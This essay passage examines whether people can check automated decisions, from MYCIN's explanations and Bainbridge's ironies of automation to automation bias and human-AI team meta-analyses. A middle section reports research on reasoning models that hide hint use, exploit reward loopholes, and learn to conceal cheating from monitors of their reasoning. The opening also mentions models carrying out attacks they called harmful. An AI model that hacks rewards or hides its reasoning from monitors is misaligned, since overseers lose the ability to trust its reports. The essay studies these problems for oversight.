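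People also do things they have just called wrong. Some drivers who agree that speeding kills still speed. They understand the word "speeding", but we rely on speed limits and cameras rather than on their opinions. This gives some support to Moor's demand that a computer prove itself at the particular job, provided the proof consists of watching it do the job. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest one possible reason why an interview is not enough: the training meant to make a model behave may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

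### Computers that don't give a damn

Winograd had already changed his argument before any of this happened. In December 2024 he replied to Morozov's essay with *Machines of Caring Grace*, and in spring 2025 he gave a talk at Berkeley on what computers can and still can't do. According to Sendfull, a design newsletter, he quoted the same line from the philosopher John Haugeland both times: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn."

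Winograd's slides for a talk that October, *What's up with AI* (2025), show the change clearly. One slide lists ten things that people have proposed as the difference between humans and computers, including understanding, meaning and intelligence. The next adds an eleventh, care. To explain it, he quotes B. Rousse and Spivak, who describe caring as the way we are already involved with things that matter to us, rather than something we have, like values we can list. They write that raising a child or healing a quarrel with a friend are "not problems with definite optimal solutions". *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025), from the Topos Institute, where he gave the talk, connects care with the question of which tasks are worth automating.

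He drew a practical rule from this in a profile by The Almanac, a local California newspaper. AI is "tremendously useful in an operational sense", he said, but people should not use it "where human care is really what matters". He added that what machines take over depends on what we allow.

The incidents of 2026 seem to fit this view very well. A model that produces text saying an attack would hurt a real person, and then carries out the attack, looks very much like something that doesn't care.

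But if care shows in what somebody does, we can test for it and perhaps train it. Anthropic found that more training aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning, which is some evidence that behaviour can improve even if nobody knows whether any feeling lies behind it. If care doesn't show in conduct, it is hard to see why a person applying for a loan should want it. The admissions committee in Dawes's study presumably cared about its students, yet a sum of three numbers was still a better way to identify the good ones.

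Winograd partly answers this. His slides call it naive to suppose that people can write down general human values, and he thinks it is the same mistake to define once and for all what matters and then optimise for it. On this view, care shows in conduct, but especially in situations that nobody thought to describe, which the tests also leave out. Anthropic's experience with its exercises supports this. But a hospital can't test a new doctor in every situation either. It relies on long familiarity with how doctors behave, and there is no obvious reason why people couldn't become similarly familiar with machines, though this would take time and the models change every few months.

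In other cases, being cared for is the whole point. The slides include a parent's account of a talking toy called Grem. A four-year-old told it that she loved it, and it replied, "I love you too!" However good the toy's replies became, that would be false unless the toy could love. Weizenbaum objected to therapy by computer on the same ground. Winograd's rule seems right for such cases, but it helps much less with the decisions that governments and lenders had handed over to computers by 1990. Weber admired bureaucracy partly because it kept love and hatred out of official business, and most taxpayers would not want an official's feelings about them to affect whether they are audited.

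## Does transparency let people check a machine's decision?

A taxpayer may be glad that nobody's feelings affect her audit and still want to know why the computer picked her return. Critics of automated decisions and many of the people who built the programs thought that a doctor or an official could catch a program's mistakes by seeing how it had reached a result. The Stanford group behind MYCIN, a program that advised on infections, worked extensively on this idea, and one of its members later gave some of the best reasons for doubting it.

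### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a way to find bugs. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the LISP code of the rule the program was trying. At the group's weekly meetings, people pointed out that the same rule in English would partly explain to a physician why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis then replaced the command with two better ones, WHY and HOW.

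In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands worked. The rules used only 60 kinds of building block, each with a template, so the program could turn any rule into English without anyone writing a description of it. MYCIN also recorded each consultation as a tree of goals. For each goal, it stored what it had asked the user, which rules it had tried, and why any had failed. WHY moved up the tree from a question to the goal behind it, and HOW moved down from a conclusion to the rules and answers that produced it.

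Their sample consultation runs like this:

1. MYCIN has already asked fourteen questions. The fifteenth is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.
2. The physician types WHY. The program displays its goal, which is to find the organism's category, and the rule it is trying. Three conditions of the rule already hold: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), it is rod-shaped, and it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.
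3. The physician types WHY again. The program displays the next goal up, which is to identify the organism, and the rule that uses the category to do so.
4. The physician types HOW with the number of the condition about oxygen. The program displays the rule that established it, which gave 0.8 for an organism that grows either way and 0.2 for one that grows only without oxygen.
5. The physician types HOW with the number of the condition about the stain. The program displays "You said so" and refers to question 11.

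The last answer is as useful as the others because, if the laboratory misread the stain, the conclusions drawn from it may all be wrong, and the physician now knows which entry to check. Moor thought that explanations like these let a physician check MYCIN's competence without knowing its overall record. That seems right when an entry is wrong, but it is less convincing when a rule is wrong. To tell that the figure of 0.8 ought to be 0.4, a physician would have to know about as much as the specialists who supplied it, and physicians were supposed to consult MYCIN because few of them knew that much.

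### What physicians said they wanted

Physicians liked the idea of explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 of them. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors who had received the questionnaire by post. All 146 were asked to rate fifteen possible demands on a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

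| The program should ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnoses and treatments | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

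In Teach and Shortliffe's survey, explanation came first among physicians' demands, and physicians did not insist on a program that was always right. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. Their questionnaire doesn't quite support this, because they asked about each demand separately and never made anyone choose between an accurate program and one that explains itself. The sample was also local, and almost everyone in it had some university tie. Teach and Shortliffe thought a national survey would give similar results, but admitted in a footnote that they couldn't be certain.

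A bigger difficulty is that the survey measured what doctors wanted, not whether getting it helped them. The history of the project lists five reasons for a program to explain its advice: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The first two help people find mistakes. Persuasion helps only when the program is right, because a persuasive explanation also makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. A program's makers therefore can't judge an explanation by how satisfied users are.

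### Why you shouldn't give tetracycline to a child

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, found their limits when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. The explanations helped students surprisingly little. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* illustrates the problem with a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. The rule exists because the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could display the rule and show that the patient was seven, but it could not explain the reason for the rule because that information was not in the program.

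Suppose a seven-year-old has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only available drug that would treat it. A doctor who knows that the rule against tetracycline exists to prevent stained teeth can decide to accept the staining and treat the infection. A doctor who sees only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would risk the child's teeth or the child's life. So a list of the rules the program used is least helpful when someone is deciding whether to override the program.

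Clancey found other things that the rules left out. A physician might wonder why MYCIN considered one possibility before another. Often the reason was that the program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order people had typed them in. Some conditions also depended on unstated assumptions. The first conditions in one rule were that the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author included the age because they assumed that nobody younger would be an alcoholic. A reader can see the age in the rule but has to guess the assumption behind it.

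The obvious remedy is to store the reasons with the rules, and Clancey partly did this. He described a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. But he also saw that each reason can itself be explained further. Somebody has to decide where to stop, because a full account of the tetracycline rule soon involves the theory of chemical bonds.

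A satisfying reason may also be false. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Research discredited that explanation, though the rule still works and the story remains a good way to remember it. When the researchers asked physicians to justify their own rules, they often couldn't, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly hadn't been using those reasons. Clancey later regretted labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He thought it would have been more accurate to call them the group's representations of what three doctors knew.

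William Swartout reached a similar conclusion at MIT while working on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes informal trials in 1979 in which medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. The program could answer their questions about its method, but not those about its reasons. When one user asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

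A third kind of question was about what the program's words meant. One user, responding to a prompt in the program about whether the patient's renal function was stable, wasn't sure whether steadily abnormal function counted. This is the same problem as Winograd's "eating", and Swartout again had to answer the question himself.

The program's explanations came directly from its code. A user who asked how it had allowed for an underactive thyroid got a list of steps, several of which only recorded the condition. One step set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but the list never plainly stated that the dose was being reduced. Swartout compared the program to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmers had used the medical reasons when they wrote the program, but they didn't include them because it could run without them.

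His solution, XPLAIN, wrote the advisory program itself from facts about the heart and general principles of treatment, and recorded how it arrived at each step. It could then look up why high calcium calls for a smaller dose of digitalis: both make it more likely that other parts of the heart will start setting its pace. This is an improvement because a doctor can see the reason and dispute it. It doesn't help much if the fact or principle is wrong, since the program will then give a bad dose with a sensible-looking reason for it.

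Swartout also warned against the easiest method, which is to write explanations in advance and attach them to parts of the program. People can then change the text and the program separately, so nobody can guarantee that the text describes what the program does. MYCIN's explanations were poor justifications, but they accurately recorded what the program had done.

### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, argues in *The Creative Computer* (1984), written with Rory Johnston, that some problem-solving methods can't be explained to anybody, and that people should therefore not use them for important decisions.

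His main example is a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977. It played the ending in which one side has a king and queen and the other a king and rook. The queen's side can nearly always force a win. Thompson's program had worked backwards through all four million positions and stored the best move for each in a table. Two strong players, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the queen against it and couldn't win in many attempts. Chess players learn never to separate the king from the rook in this ending, but the program did so repeatedly. When they asked about its strategy, the program had no way to explain it, and Thompson could tell them only that the move was in the table.

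A program can also fail in the opposite way. One that chooses moves by searching ahead can print its whole analysis, but the printout may contain a million positions. Michie estimated that a person takes in about 30 bits of information a second and can keep about seven items in mind at once. He called the narrow band between these extremes the "human window", where a program uses roughly as much memory and calculation as a person would. Rule-based programs such as MYCIN were a start towards this. He didn't think a friendly display could bring a program into the window from outside, and compared adding one to handing out telescopes in Dover so that people could look at the Eiffel Tower.

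Programs that people could follow would sometimes perform worse. Michie accepted this because machines were getting cheaper and people weren't. For jobs of low or middling difficulty, he thought a program could be obscure as long as it did what its user wanted. For harder jobs, he imagined that authorities might one day refuse to certify a system whose strategies nobody could follow, much as they already refused cars that weren't roadworthy.

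He supported the demand with two examples. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a stuck valve cut off part of the cooling water. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes, and the operators made things worse. A presidential commission blamed "inappropriate operator action", which it attributed to confusion. At a Dutch steel mill that Hoogovens had automated in 1975, production fell. The operators didn't understand the theory behind the control programs, and they couldn't see the steel because the new design had enclosed it. They intervened only when something was plainly going wrong, and sometimes left the controls unattended.

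The steel mill is the better evidence, because people there failed to supervise a computer that they didn't understand. At Three Mile Island the operators had too many alarms to make sense of. That is a reason for better displays, but it is little evidence about how a computer should reason. Michie also cites the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, and says that an officer who receives one must be able to ask, "What makes you think that?" In June 1980 the answer would have been that a message from NORAD had reported missiles. The officers could have learned from this which message to doubt, but they still needed the satellites and radars to find out that it was false.

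Thompson's table also counts against Michie's view to some extent. The table was right where the masters' rule of thumb was wrong, so a player who overruled the program because its move made no sense would have given up a good defence. Michie also mentions a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could not explain its answers. He thought it could save lives, but the doctors used it only under pressure from above. If he was right about its value, their refusal to trust unexplained answers could have seriously harmed some patients. Whether to accept that risk of harm depends on how well people can test the program in some other way. Here, they could have compared its diagnoses with what surgeons later found.

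### Changing the assumptions

Winograd wanted a different kind of openness that would let people argue about what went into the calculation. As evidence, he cited Robert Howard's study of World Bank staff who tried out different assumptions in front of borrowers. Howard said this made the staff's decisions more transparent, so others could hold the staff to account and negotiate with them.

Suppose a loan for an irrigation scheme depends on the price of rice. A MYCIN-style explanation would trace a refusal back to a low forecast price and stop there, because a person had entered that figure. The World Bank's staff could change the forecast itself. If the borrower pointed out that local rice sells for more, the banker could enter the higher price, and both would see whether the decision changed.

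Winograd thought expert systems were badly suited to checking decisions, because specialists built the knowledge base in a laboratory and other people applied it in the field. When a user disagreed with a rule, the person who wrote it was not there to discuss it.

The example is appealing, but the evidence is thin. Howard presented it in a conference address in 1986, and the passage Winograd quotes is the bankers' own description of their work. It doesn't show that the loans turned out better, or what the borrowers thought of the conversations. The setting was also unusually favourable. The World Bank lends large sums to governments, which have economists of their own, and an afternoon spent discussing assumptions is worthwhile if it prevents a bad dam from being built. A person applying for a credit card has no banker to talk to and no forecast to offer. Even at the World Bank, the staff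 decided which assumptions anyone could change in the program.

### Experiments with apartments and exam questions

By 2021, researchers had directly tested the assumption that explanations help people notice a machine's mistakes. They gave explanations to some people but not others, then compared how well the two groups spotted the mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a formula. The formula used either two facts about an apartment or eight. Some people saw only its prediction, while others also saw the weight it gave each fact, so they could work out how it had arrived at the price. People who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were better at predicting its output, so they had understood it. But people who saw the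 weights were worse at noticing the formula's large mistakes on odd apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suggested that the extra numbers had overloaded them.

This is a problem for the arguments of both Michie and the MYCIN group. A formula that uses only two facts is well inside the human window. People could follow the arithmetic, but doing so seems to have distracted them from the apartment itself.

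Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were favourable and to answer questions from a law school entrance test. People did better with the AI's recommendation than without it. Adding an explanation did not improve their results further, but it made them more likely to accept the recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was correct.

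That result also shows why a rise in accuracy is poor evidence that people are checking the program. Suppose a program answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right, and explanations lead people to accept an additional 5 percent of its right answers and 5 percent of its wrong ones. They accept 40 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones, so their score rises by 30. A hospital that looked only at the score would conclude that explanations helped its doctors supervise the program, though the doctors had become worse at catching its errors. Finding out whether explanations help people check requires counting how many wrong answers they accept, separately from the right ones.

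Neither experiment rules out a better explanation. The participants were mostly ordinary people working online on small tasks, and a physician with a real patient may take more care. A physician may also have examined the patient, and so know things that the program doesn't. But the results fit the distinction that Clancey and Swartout drew. The weights showed people what the formula did and gave them no help in deciding whether that was sensible for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. (People also follow machines when there is no explanation at all, a tendency known as automation bias.)

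### When a model writes out its reasoning

Language models seem to offer the explanation that Clancey and Swartout wanted. A current model asked why a seven-year-old shouldn't have tetracycline can describe the harm to the teeth, explain the chemistry to a pharmacist, and weigh the risk against that of a dangerous infection. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. But this text is no longer a record of the program's steps, so it may leave out what actually produced the answer. Swartout saw the same weakness in explanations written in advance.

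Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer without looking inside the model. They ask a question, then ask it again with something added that ought to be irrelevant. If the answer changes, the addition must have influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, and biases of this sort lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percent. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

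Those models lacked the training in long reasoning that later became common. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models that had it. They added a hint to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. In a second experiment, they trained a model on tasks with a deliberate loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The model learned to use the loophole on more than 99 percent of the questions, but in most versions of the task it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

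Both tested models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The method is also limited because a model can easily use a hint without any reasoning, but may need to write down its plan for a long task. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had one model read another's reasoning during programming tasks, which caught far more cheating than watching its actions alone. But when they penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

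Google later found much the same in its own training run, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate the effect of training a model on its written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. It looked for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

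Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 of them unmentioned. If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs of hacking, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them unmentioned, roughly four times as many as before. Somebody who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model wrote about hacking as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to write about hacking less often.

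Even after this training, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning remained worth reading. An admission there is strong evidence that something is wrong, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model behaved properly. How weak depends on how the developer trained the model, which outsiders usually can't see, and on how well the model can control what it writes. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, still does better than any current model on a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet.

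### The doctor, the applicant and the auditor

A person who has to accept or reject one result, often in a hurry, benefits most from seeing the facts the program used. A physician, for example, can compare the stain in MYCIN's record with the laboratory's report. The experiments suggest that showing how the program combined the facts helps less and can do harm. The kind of reasons Swartout wanted should help a physician decide whether a rule fits an unusual patient, at least if she knows enough medicine to question them. She would do well to form her own view before reading a fluent explanation.

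The person affected by a decision, by contrast, often knows the facts of her case better than anyone else. Suppose a lender turns her down because of three late payments, two of which belong to somebody with the same name. She can see the mistake from the list of facts, without the model's weights, but she needs a person with the power to correct it. Several legal systems now give people some right to reasons. If the facts are right but the rule is unfair, the list is much less use to her, because she can't tell from one refusal whether the lender treats everyone in her street the same way.

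Auditors can find that out because they have many cases and time to compare them. They can check a program's results against what later happened, and they can use the researchers' method of changing one detail and running the case again. If they changed an alcoholic patient's age from 18 to 16, MYCIN would stop applying the rule about alcoholism, and they would discover the rule author's belief about teenagers without reading the program. The same test works on a language model, regardless of what its written reasoning mentions. That reasoning is still a useful guide to what to test next, provided the developer hasn't trained the model to omit relevant factors. To do all this, auditors need access to the program and the training records, and a company can publish pages of explanations for its customers without granting any access.

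## Does a human in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

Auditors usually arrive after a program has turned people down. The critics' other remedy is to have a person supervise the program as it works, with the power to stop a bad decision before it takes effect. People on both sides of the argument like this idea because an organisation can keep its computer and still tell the public that a human decides. But it protects people only if the supervisor notices when the computer is wrong, and psychologists have a good deal of evidence about how often people notice such errors.

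### Ten ways to share a job

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) gave an early and very hopeful account of people and computers working together. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, had recorded how he spent his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He wanted computers to take over this clerical work. People would set the goals, propose hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results.

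He also left very improbable situations to people, since a computer would have no routine for them. Each one is unlikely, but he pointed out that the chance of at least one occurring is often much too high to neglect.

In the partnership Licklider envisioned, a person works with the computer all day and so knows what it is doing when an unusual case comes up. He contrasted this with large control systems already in use, where operators mainly did the work that had proved too hard to automate and were "more to help than to be helped". He called these systems "semi-automatic", a word that also appears in SAGE's full name, and described them as failed attempts at full automation. Many later systems also left rare cases to people, but without the partnership that was supposed to prepare them.

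*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and set out a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | carries out what the person has decided |
| 2 | lists the options |
| 3 | lists the options and suggests one |
| 4 | chooses an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
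| 5 | chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | acts, and tells the person if it judges that they should know |
| 10 | decides whether to act, and whether to tell anyone |

A person is in the loop up to level 6. If that person is distracted, nothing happens at level 5 but the action goes ahead at level 6, even though the step between them looks small.

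The scale describes who has the power to decide, not how well they use it. Sharing more of the work between people and computers also doesn't always improve performance. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several levels in a simulated control task. Performance was worse when people and the computer came up with options together than when either did so alone.

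Winograd wanted computers to stay near the bottom of the scale, like Quick Medical Reference, the advisory version of the diagnostic program CADUCEUS. He thought an advisory program could succeed by giving an expert relevant material to interpret, even if it never reached a diagnosis. For nuclear power plants, he proposed a similar system that would monitor conditions and give the staff warnings, reports and summaries.

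These two examples are less alike than he suggests. A doctor who consults QMR has already examined the patient and has some diagnoses in mind, so the program can only add to the list. Plant operators who know a computer will warn them of trouble may stop looking for it themselves.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought this was almost bound to happen. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants that run a continuous process, with some examples from aircraft. It starts with designers who consider human operators unreliable and want to eliminate them. The designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators, who usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

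Taking over from a computer requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few small adjustments. Beginners overshoot and overcorrect, which makes the output swing around the target. After a long time watching a computer do the work, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and it is then hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy handling. The computer has probably failed because something unusual is happening, so taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation.

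Automation also weakens operators' knowledge of the plant. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge thought they would understand and remember little of what they learned only in a classroom. The first automated plants relied on operators who had once controlled them by hand, and she worried that the next generation would never get that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some manual operators came to work fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for it. But an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm must act on very little information.

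Having the operator merely watch and call a supervisor doesn't help much, because the supervisor will be out of practice too. Bainbridge also cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working. Managers often try to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

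Bainbridge's most serious objection is that an operator who has to check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. No one can follow the computer's decisions in real time, because it works too quickly and takes too much into account, so the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has no good basis for judging that either.

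Bainbridge did propose remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until the fault is out of control. If a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Michie's "human window" is much the same idea. Bainbridge ends with the irony that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because the operators get the least practice.

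Some of this applies only to machinery. Unlike an industrial process, a benefit claim doesn't become unstable if an official sets it aside for a few hours, and Bainbridge found people impressive at solving problems when they weren't short of time. But an official who approves a computer's recommendations all day has the same trouble staying alert as a plant operator, and gradually loses the habit of working out a claim from the beginning.

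Calling the task "impossible" also seems too strong. A person can check the computer by using information it doesn't have, though not by redoing the same calculation more slowly from the same data. The officers of June 1980 could not have analysed a missile track faster than NORAD's computers, but they could ask whether the satellites had detected anything.

### What the aid didn't mention

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people with a computer aid stop checking for themselves. They compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today (2000), the researchers used a basic flight simulator and gave the aid to half of their 80 student volunteers. The students who had only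 their instruments performed better.

Automation bias, the habit of following the machine, causes two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by failing to act because the system gave no alert, and a commission error by following the system's advice although other evidence shows it is wrong. The volunteers with only their instruments couldn't make either error because they had no alerts or advice to rely on and had to read the instruments.

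*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares how people handled the same events with and without an automated aid. It confirms that the omission errors came from having the aid, not from general inattention. But people with the aid did modestly better on all the other events, where the aid worked. Whether such an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious the missed events are.

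Students on a simple simulator may not behave like professionals, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots trained on "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots had opportunities to make both kinds of error. Telling some of them that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But the researchers found this link only when they analysed the results afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check things. The pilots also tended to remember seeing signs that weren't there but would have justified their decisions, so it is risky to rely on reviewers' own accounts of how they reached a decision.

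Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid failed to report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong advice (commission errors). Training that warned people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That makes sense, because people can learn to question advice when it appears, but when the aid misses an event, nothing on the screen prompts them to question it.

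Even a system that only gives warnings, as Winograd proposed for power plants, can lead people to miss problems it doesn't flag. QMR is probably safer because it does nothing until a doctor consults it.

### Two hundred mistakes in ten thousand

Even an alert reviewer can add more errors than they remove. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer checks all 10,000, corrects 30 percent of the mistakes, and overturns 1 percent of the 9,800 decisions that were right. This removes 60 errors and adds 98, so the total rises from 200 to 238.

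This reviewer isn't careless, and is thirty times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The trouble is that there are so many more right ones. If $e$ is the share of the program's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of the wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and $h$ the share of the right ones that the reviewer overturns, then review reduces the number of errors only if

$$\frac{c}{h} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

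When 2 percent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one for overrides to correct more mistakes than they introduce, so thirty times isn't enough. This means more than half of the overrides must be right, as in the examples of the parole officials and the professor's broken leg. Here, only 60 of the 158 overrides are right.

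Quite modest changes reverse the result. Each row of the table changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was.

| Change | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 238 |
| The reviewer overturns 0.5 percent of right decisions | 200 | 189 |
| The reviewer corrects 60 percent of mistakes | 200 | 178 |
| The program gets 1,000 decisions wrong | 1,000 | 790 |
| The reviewer sees only 550 doubtful cases, which include 150 of the mistakes | 200 | 159 |

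The approach in the last row is the most useful because it doesn't require a better reviewer. But it needs a way to identify the doubtful cases, and the 50 mistakes outside that group go unchecked.

As with the parole forecasts, the result can also change if some errors are worse than others. A hospital might reasonably accept 98 unnecessary tests to catch 60 infections it would otherwise miss.

An organisation may easily miss the harm its reviewers do. If its staff used to get 1,000 of these decisions wrong on their own, and the program and reviewers together get 250 wrong, it can truthfully announce that errors have fallen by three quarters. It would find out that the program did better alone only by comparing the reviewed decisions with the program's own.

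### Hotel reviews and birds

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is the usual arrangement when an organisation promises a human in the loop.

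Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with newer studies of generative AI only, nearly all of which were not in the first set. This time AI agents did most of the searching and reading. The results are given as $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
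|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This shortfall was no smaller for generative AI, even though it can discuss its advice in ordinary language.

The average combines opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, adding a person lowered the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI was better than the people, but the combination outperformed both by 0.46 when the people were better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each task.

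| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. They would have scored 73 percent if they had accepted all of them. In the bird task, people knew enough to recognise many of the AI's mistakes, and the AI helped them with some of their own. Vaccaro and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, but it fits Bainbridge's argument well. People supervise a machine well when it is worse than they are at the task, but organisations don't usually want to buy such a machine.

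Only 171 of the newer analysis's 1,955 results include the AI working alone, so the figure of −0.35 comes from a small part of the evidence. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Results in both analyses vary so much between experiments that an average can't predict how a particular hospital or tax office will do.

Most of these experiments also differ from real supervision in how often the machine is wrong. People working with an AI that gets 27 percent of its answers wrong get constant practice in disagreeing with it. A reviewer whose program is wrong 2 percent of the time might see one mistake in a day of fifty files, and people are bad at such monotonous watching. The experiments may therefore overstate how well reviewers would do in an office. But they measure average performance on many similar questions, so they can't show the value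 of a person who prevents one disaster in ten years.

The more encouraging results concern how people and AI divide the work. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between options, but not when it was to create something, such as a text or a picture. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can take over, whereas in the decision tasks the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis had more such cases, and in it dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the division caused the improvement. Dividing the work is still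 closer to what Licklider proposed than having a person approve finished decisions.

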